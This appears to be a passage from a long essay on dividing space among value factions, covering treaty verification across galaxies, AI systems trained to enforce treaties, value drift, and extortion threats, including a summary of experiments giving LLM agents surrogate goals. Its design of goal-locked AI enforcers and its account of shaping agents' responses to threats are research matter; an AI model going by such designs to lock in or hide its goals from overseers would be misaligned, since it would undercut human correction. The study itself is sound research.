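The congress could send representatives of every faction back to each galaxy to see whether it was keeping its promises. Tomasik asks what would stop the galaxy from destroying them. The galaxy might have to prove at the next session that it hadn't interfered with them, but he doubts that anyone could verify the proof. Deceiving them might be easier than destroying them. An inspector who arrives as a signal has to run on a computer there, and if the hosts own it, they can show her a simulated region full of contented robots. She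 would be safer with her own hardware, but it would have to travel by ship, which takes longer than a signal, and the hosts could still decide where she went.

If she finds a breach and reports it, her report may take 55 million years to arrive, and any response has to make the journey back. The response may also achieve little. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that star systems may be far easier to defend than to conquer, so that whoever holds them at the start can keep them indefinitely. That would reassure a group that only wanted its own region, but a group that had sold its land would struggle to take it back from a buyer who cheated.

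With 150 rounds of messages, the group could hand over a thirtieth of a region after each satisfactory report and stop if the reports turned bad. Tomasik notes that people who deal with each other repeatedly have much stronger reasons to cooperate than people who meet once. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the successful strategies cooperated first and answered betrayal with betrayal. But because the universe is expanding, there will be a last round, after which neither side can reward or punish the other. If the other side wants only the land, it has no reason to keep its promises after receiving the last piece. If both sides foresee this, trust may break down earlier.

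### Terms fixed before anyone leaves

Agreements are much easier to check while everyone still lives around one star, because messages take only hours and each group can examine the others' ships before they leave. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how to make the future better*, suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting the seizure of resources beyond Earth, perhaps by treaty.

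The groups could spend millions of years developing better ways to check the treaty and lose only a small share of the galaxies. Ord calculates that about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies slip out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would therefore lose about 0.02% of them, ten million years about 0.2%, and 50 million years about 1%. The reforms in the trading example take 2% from the other groups, ten times as much as they would lose from a ten-million-year delay.

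All this assumes that nobody leaves early. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light towards every star system in the Milky Way and all the galaxies beyond it. One group that secretly gathered that much energy could claim most of the territory, and no later ship could overtake the first ones by much, if at all. A treaty would have to control who can launch anything, without a single failure, for as long as the delay lasted.

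Another reason to sign early is that rival powers have reason to promise each other a share while they don't know which of them will come out on top, but the winner has no such reason afterwards. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares this to insurance, which has to be bought before the damage happens. Early deals suit a weak group rather well, but Forethought worries that people will commit themselves before they are wise enough. It would require them to show that they understood the terms, limit how much they could stake, and cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. A reader commented that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. A right to cancel could make this easier, since a region in another galaxy could claim that the whole treaty was misconceived from the start, and no court could hear the case.

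### Contracts that enforce themselves

If superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", as Forethought suggests, the parties would have much less need to trust each other. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how this might work. The parties would write a treaty and train an AI system to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. They would then either put that system in charge or build every military and police machine to obey the treaty. They would keep copies of the system in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. They would also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions, which will learn and change, still have the same goal.

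If every ship carried such an enforcer, no region would need inspectors or messages from home, so the method would work as well in the 70 silent regions as in the other 30.

However, it relies on people being able to give an AI system exactly the goal they intend. The parties must also understand one another's systems well enough to confirm this, and Forethought says only that future advances would make that possible in principle. The enforcer must also cover every weapon and every factory that could make one, or a region could build a second army not bound by the treaty. Some groups might reasonably refuse to hand over that much power for a reform that leaves them 2% worse off.

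The comparison with Madison also shows a weakness. His ghost could explain what he meant in 1787, but someone would have to tell him what a computer was. An enforcer that left Earth before settlement would have to guess how its makers would apply the treaty to inventions they never imagined. Nobody at home would find out if it guessed badly in a region beyond the reach of messages.

### Billions of years of changing minds

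Even in an honest region, later inhabitants may not want what its founders wanted. Ord thinks a civilisation's values could drift so far over such periods that we might hardly say it had survived, and he doesn't know whether the change would usually be for the better. Tomasik doubts that anyone can preserve the goals of complex digital minds that keep learning for billions of years. He expects galaxies that don't communicate to diverge, perhaps to the point of conflict.

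Forethought is less sure that the future will be so changeable. Values have changed in the past partly because people died and could not choose what their children believed. Digital people might live indefinitely, make their own convictions immune to argument, and design successors who share them. This could preserve a belief in eternal punishment just as well as a promise not to cause suffering.

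A treaty would have to last a very long time to be worth the land. Suppose that without it a region's suffering would be spread evenly over ten trillion years. The group needs the reforms to last a sixteenth of that, or 625 billion years, which is more than four times as long as the regions will stay in contact. If the treaty has a constant chance of collapsing, the chance must be below about 1 in 625 per billion years. No human institution provides evidence about rates that low.

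But keeping the land doesn't avoid the problem. Someone has to keep the five regions empty, and those guardians may change their minds too. If the guardians last for a fraction g of the ten trillion years and the reforms for a fraction f, the totals are

1,000 − 50g without the trade

1,000 − 800f with it

If the guardians and the reforms last equally long, the trade is better, however short that time is. Keeping the land is better only if the guardians last more than 16 times as long. That is conceivable, because a machine that keeps a region empty has a simple job and no citizens to persuade it to stop, while reforms have to survive among people who may find them inconvenient.

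### Mixing instead of dividing

Tomasik also describes two arrangements without separate territories. In one, the parties could agree on a single mixture of what they all want, and every probe would carry it. In the other, each galaxy could have settlers from every faction, in proportion to the factions' power, and the settlers would keep one another in check.

With a common mixture, suffering reducers would have to examine one design on Earth instead of 100 regions in space. Tomasik adds that no group could cheat by colonising more than its fair share, because every galaxy would contain the same things. But the arrangement works only if the mixture stays the same. Any mistake in the design, such as overlooking some kind of suffering, would also recur in every galaxy, whereas mistakes might differ between separate territories.

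A balance of factions depends less on a perfect design. The suffering-focused group would hold a twentieth of every region instead of five whole regions. In each region, it could sell two fifths of its share for the 80% cut and keep the rest as a base. This would bring the total to 194, the same as when it sold two whole regions, but its members would now live beside the people who had made the promise. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, news of a breach would reach them within 100,000 years, and usually far sooner.

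Tomasik's main worry is that factions in some galaxies might fight until one is eliminated. Other galaxies might not be able to confirm what had happened or send police to put it right. If the majority in ten of the 100 regions got rid of the suffering reducers, took their land and returned to the old methods, the total would rise to about 275, still far below 950. But a war in every galaxy could do much more harm, so a group that expected bad relations with its neighbours might prefer separate territories.

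Other groups would give up a lot. Someone who went into space to live by her community's rules would have permanent neighbours who disapproved of those rules and had the power to object. A deep ecologist could no longer have a galaxy of untouched wilderness. People would also lose some freedom to multiply, because keeping the balance would require a rule to stop a faction of digital minds from copying itself until it outnumbered everyone else. Such a rule would be hard on total utilitarians. Ord sees advantages in isolation, which stops a disaster in one region from spreading and might allow each outpost more liberty.

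So most groups would want something in return for mixing, and a group with a twentieth of the power might not be able to bargain for both the reforms and neighbours to monitor them. The exceptions are people who care mostly about life near Earth, because they would lose almost nothing if the mixing began in the next galaxy.

### Promises kept in ignorance

Inspectors, enforcers and rival factions mainly guard against regions that knowingly break their promises. But a region may keep its promise as it understands it and still contain suffering, because its people are wrong about which systems can suffer. Suppose all 100 regions make the 80% cut, but each also contains 5 units of suffering in machines that everyone there believes feel nothing. An honest inspector who shared that belief would report a total of 200 units, when the true total was 700.

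Penalties could make this worse. A region that faces punishment for any suffering it discovers has a good reason not to look. It would be better to reward regions that investigate and report what they find, even if some admit that they caused suffering for a long time.

Distance is less of an obstacle to sending updates than to inspection. The silent regions can't send anything home, but light from home can overtake the settlers' ships, so Earth could keep sending them its discoveries about consciousness for billions of years. Forethought imagines probes that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. An enforcer could use such messages to update its list of systems that suffer without changing the promise itself. Whoever sent the messages would then have great power over every region. To limit that power, the treaty could let updates add protections but never remove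 them, though a region whose economy used many machines that might be able to suffer would probably object.

The regions might agree more easily if they chose in advance who would settle disputed questions. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could act as a trusted arbiter on questions that people can't otherwise resolve, and that groups could make deals that depend on its answers. A region that is certain its machines feel nothing expects to lose nothing by promising to switch them off if the arbiter finds that they suffer, so it might make that promise in exchange for very little land. If the region were asked for the same promise after the arbiter had ruled against it, it would know that it would lose the machines, and it would ask for much more land.

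## Does caring about suffering everywhere invite threats?

In every deal considered so far, other regions caused suffering for reasons of their own, such as cheaper robots or authentic wilderness. But a region that knows a suffering-focused group will make concessions to reduce suffering could threaten to cause more of it solely to extort those concessions. The group could then lose everything it hoped to trade.

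Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would spend on things he doesn't value. Bob can give in and lose the resources, or refuse and risk the suffering. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whereas after a moral trade both sides think the world has improved.

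People who care about suffering everywhere are more exposed to threats than people who care only about their own region, because anyone can cause suffering without leaving home. To harm anything that people with regional values care about, others would have to reach their region.

### Trades and threats

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, the situation we compare it to. An offer would make someone better off than the baseline, while a threat would make her worse off if she refused. For a suffering-focused group, the most useful baseline is what the other party would have done if nobody had been willing to give it anything in return.

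Suppose region 40 trains its robots with a painful algorithm that causes 10 units of suffering, because it is profitable. Region 41 has always used a painless one, and switches to the painful one only because it expects the group to pay it to switch back. Both regions now ask for a fiftieth of a region in return for stopping.

| | Suffering if nobody ever pays | Suffering if the group pays | Suffering if the region expects payment but the group refuses |
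|---|---|---|---|
| Region 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Region 41 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The requests look the same when they arrive, because paying prevents 10 units of suffering in either region. But the group's willingness to pay has helped in region 40, whereas in region 41 it has created the problem that the payment solves. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the group would be better off if everyone knew that it never paid. It would be worse off in region 40 and better off in region 41.

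A single request can also combine trade and extortion. Region 42 might cause 10 units of suffering for profit, then raise this to 25 in the hope of a larger payment. Paying to end the first 10 units would be a trade, and paying to end the other 15 would be giving in to extortion.

### Why outsiders may not know the baseline

An inspector can't observe the baseline, because it describes something that didn't happen. Region 41's owners could say that they switched algorithms to save money, and they know far more about their costs than she does. The date of the switch doesn't show why they switched either. A region might adopt painful methods before anyone has offered to pay, because its founders have read what suffering-focused people write and expect an offer.

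Payments could encourage suffering even if nobody plans extortion. If the group regularly pays owners to close painful factories, those owners will have more land than owners who never built any. They can then found more regions and run them as they ran the first ones.

People also disagree about whether the baseline should be what would happen or what ought to happen. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, a paper in legal philosophy, discusses a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and proposes to stop if the slave does something in return. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat him. The paper warns that if the baseline is what the victim can expect, a sadist could claim his own cruelty as part of it.

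A suffering-focused person may see region 40's owners the same way, since she thinks they should never have caused the suffering they want her to pay them to end. But paying them would still reduce suffering, while being willing to pay region 41 would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on the question. She could use the moral baseline to decide whom to blame and the factual one to decide whom to pay.

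A definition of coercion can also be too broad. The same notes mention an account on which Smith coerces Jones if Smith offers to change his television habit for a fee and Jones strongly disapproves of the habit. By that standard, nearly every deal for gentler algorithms would involve coercion. The factual baseline gives the more sensible answer that Smith isn't coercing Jones, because Smith would be watching television anyway.

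### What executed threats could do

According to Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, people are coerced only if they give in at least partly because of the threat. A group that refuses to give in is therefore not coerced in his sense. But the other side may then execute the threat, causing the suffering because the group refused.

In the 100-region example, trade reduces the total from 1,000 units of suffering to 200. If somebody then uses one region to carry out a threat that causes 1,000 units, the total rises to 1,200. This is worse than having no agreement, even though 99 regions have kept their promises.

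The trade could still be worth the risk. It prevents 750 of the 950 units that a plain division leaves, so it remains the better choice unless it raises the chance of such an executed threat by more than 75 percentage points. However, a region that someone devotes to causing suffering could contain far more than 1,000 units. If an executed threat caused 100,000 units, the trade would be a mistake if it raised the chance of that threat by more than 0.75 percentage points.

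A footnote in Forethought's *better futures* shows that the damage threats do to the future's value depends on how much weight suffering gets. In its example, executed threats take up 1% of all resources and do as much harm as possible. If good and bad count equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources could have produced and one for the harm they do. If bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing, because the threats produce 100 units of bad and the remaining resources produce at most 99 units of good.

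Forethought then asks which moral views would still allow a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value possible. It assumes that groups can trade but executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources. The answer depends partly on whether a view sets an upper limit on value and whether it adds up good and bad together or separately.

The next table uses invented figures to show the difference. They describe a future with 1,000 units of good and 200 units of bad from executed threats. On views with an upper limit, value cannot rise above 100. Views that weigh bad more heavily count it ten times as much as good.

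| Type of view | Value of this future | Forethought's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit; good and bad added together; bad not much heavier | 100 | A mostly-great future is likely |
| Upper limit; added together; bad much heavier | −1,000 | Unlikely |
| Upper limit; added separately; lower limit of −100 | 0 | Probably no better than zero |
| Upper limit; added separately; no lower limit | −100 | Probably worse than nothing |
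| No upper limit; bad not much heavier | 800 | Uncertain |
| No upper limit; bad much heavier | −1,000 | Unlikely |

On the first view, the good minus the bad is 800, far above the limit, so the threats make no difference. If a view adds good and bad separately, the first 100 units of good reach the limit, and the other 900 can't offset any of the 200 units of bad. If a view has no upper limit, 800 might still be only a small part of what was possible. In that case, Forethought thinks a mostly-great future is plausible only if other groups can easily satisfy the view while pursuing their own aims.

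An absolute negative utilitarian doesn't fit neatly into the table, because she counts only the 200 units of suffering.

Forethought also warns that people with the correct moral view could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat, because they may be less willing to threaten others. Suppose extorters take all five regions from the suffering-focused group before it can trade any. The group then has nothing to offer in exchange for reforms, and if the new owners run those regions like the rest, the total is 1,000 instead of 200.

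Selling the regions early in exchange for reforms would give the group some protection, because nobody could then demand the regions from it. But the group could still lose the reforms, because an owner might threaten it to be released from them.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that threats will use a meaningful share of resources, and Forethought does not estimate how likely that is. It says that researchers are reluctant to publish on threats because learning about them can make them more likely, so there is very little public writing on the subject. It adds that it has not looked deeply into the issue.

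### A policy of never paying

If nobody expects the group to give in, threatening it brings no reward. The group could therefore announce in advance that it will never give in, and try to make this believable. It would have to mean this even when refusing led to real suffering, which is hard for people who judge each choice by its results. They could always prevent 10 units of suffering by giving in to region 41's demand just this once.

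The policy can also fail if the other side doesn't believe it, or has committed just as firmly to carrying out its threats, in which case the two commitments together produce the worst outcome. Baumann adds in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that refusing to give in leaves threateners worse off, which may give them a reason to punish the group for adopting the policy. He does not consider this decisive, and thinks commitments to refuse may turn out to be valuable.

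A complete ban on payments would also prevent honest trade. The group could instead refuse only extortion, but to tell extortion from trade, it would need to know the baseline, which is what the other party would have done if it had no prospect of being paid.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann instead proposes changing what people threaten to do. In his example, Alice wants above all to stay alive, so others might threaten to kill her. She therefore adopts a surrogate goal, a new aim with no importance of its own, such as preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares enough about this goal, people will threaten to create the sphere instead, and carrying out the threat will only produce a harmless metal ball.

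Humans can't easily change what they care about, so Baumann is thinking mainly of advanced AI systems. A suffering-focused group might give a surrogate goal to an AI system that bargains on its behalf. In the 100-region example, carrying out a threat would then fill a region with platinum instead of suffering, and the total would stay at about 200.

The new goal would not stop anyone from taking the group's land. Baumann wants the system to respond to threats involving the sphere as it would have responded to the original threats, so it would sometimes give in and hand over land. He also wants the new goal to be no more attractive to threateners than the original, because otherwise the group would lose more land than before. If the new goal is less attractive, threateners will keep targeting the original one.

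Even a well-chosen surrogate goal may not deflect threats. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people judge what others value by watching what they do. A system that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives little sign of caring about them, but preventing them wastes the group's resources. This problem might be easier to solve if outsiders could inspect the system's goals directly. The two sides may also have private information about which threats would be easier to carry out. The group could allow for this by making the surrogate a slightly easier target, but that would weaken its bargaining position.

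Another problem arises when many people care about the same thing. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to create her sphere affects only her. Similarly, many owners in a divided cosmos may care a little about suffering, so a threat to cause it would affect them all. They would probably need to coordinate their surrogate goals, which Baumann considers difficult.

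Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe are the first experiments on the idea, reported in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They used older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In one of their examples, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob's AI agent should react the same way if she instead threatens to burn $100, which would not harm him.

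They tested this on 101 scenarios. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training a model on suitable examples worked much better, as did dividing the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

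The experiments show that a model can treat two threats alike, but they don't show that other parties would choose the harmless one. If the agent cares equally about both, a threatener has no reason to prefer either, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. They also say that interactions among three or more parties raise problems they haven't solved, and a cosmos of 100 regions would have many more parties than that.

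Surrogate goals belong to a larger family of agreements called safe Pareto improvements, which leave everyone at least as well off however the conflict would otherwise have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. In their version, both players score −9 if both dare, and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, the scores are 5 for that player and 1 for the other. The players then agree beforehand on a substitute game, with actions and payments arranged so that each score v becomes

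0.5v + 2.5

Now both players score −2 if both dare and 4 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player scores 5 and the other scores 3. Nobody does worse in any outcome than in the original game. Since the substitute game has the same structure as the original, Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect people to play it the same way. The players can therefore accept it even if each believes the other would have given in.

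This method is useful for regions that can't agree about what would happen without a deal. It reduces the damage from a conflict but doesn't remove the reward for starting one. The parties must also be able to commit beforehand, and the method can't help when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as with the absolute negative utilitarian and the sadist.

### A rule that every region enforces

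All regions could instead agree to punish anyone who makes threats. Many groups would have a reason to sign, because threats could also target what they value, such as forests for ecologists or holy places for believers. Governments already do something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long tradition, including Hobbes, Locke and Kant, in which the state may use force partly to stop people from using it against one another. Kant described this use of force as hindering something that would itself hinder freedom.

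Forethought doubts that a legal system could reliably prevent the most harmful threats and still be stable and acceptable to everyone. Laws today forbid extortion and blackmail, and many let people escape contracts they signed under duress. But they set a high threshold, so it isn't illegal for Bob to ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. Forethought suspects that existing law has no clearer line because it is very difficult to draw one objectively.

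A ban on threats would face the baseline problem again, since a court would have to decide why region 41 changed its algorithm. The regions could avoid this by banning actions instead of motives. For example, they could list the painful methods in use when they sign and forbid anyone to adopt a worse one. Region 41 would then break the rule whatever its reasons. But a region that invented a painful but useful method would need permission to use it, and an extorter could look for a harm the list had missed.

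The rule would also need to cover agreements made out of fear. Hobbes thought such agreements were valid, which would let an extorter keep his gains. But if fear makes an agreement void, a region that regrets an honest trade can claim that someone threatened it. A ban would also be as hard to enforce between distant regions as any other agreement.

### Silence, refusal or an early ban

A group that kept quiet about its values might avoid attracting threats, but suffering-focused people have already published a great deal about theirs. They also can't ask other regions for reforms without revealing that they care about suffering there. But like any negotiator, they can keep private how much they would be willing to concede.

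The harm from refusing to trade is easier to estimate, at 750 more units of suffering in the example. Refusing also protects a group only partly, because the group still cares about suffering and others may believe it would give in to threats. Refusal makes sense if trading would greatly increase the chance of a very large threat being carried out, but nobody has published evidence that it would.

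The group has a stronger case for seeking a general ban on threats before anyone divides space. Like other terms, a ban would be easier to agree on and check then, and most of the painful practices a treaty might list would not yet have begun in other regions. Groups that expect to gain from threats, or that have little others could threaten, are the most likely to refuse. Forethought thinks we should try hard to prevent threats from being carried out, even if this requires sacrifices, so it may be worth giving up some of the reforms to win these groups over.

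The group can also trade without rewarding bad behaviour. Earlier, it gave up two of its five regions for an 80% cut in suffering. It could divide those two equally among the owners of the other 95, giving each about a fiftieth of a region for meeting the same standard, whatever methods they had used before. Region 41's owner would then gain nothing by switching to a painful algorithm, because they would get the same share without switching. Some owners would get land for doing what they would have done anyway. Owners could still threaten to do something worse unless the group gave them more, so equal shares would work best alongside a ban.
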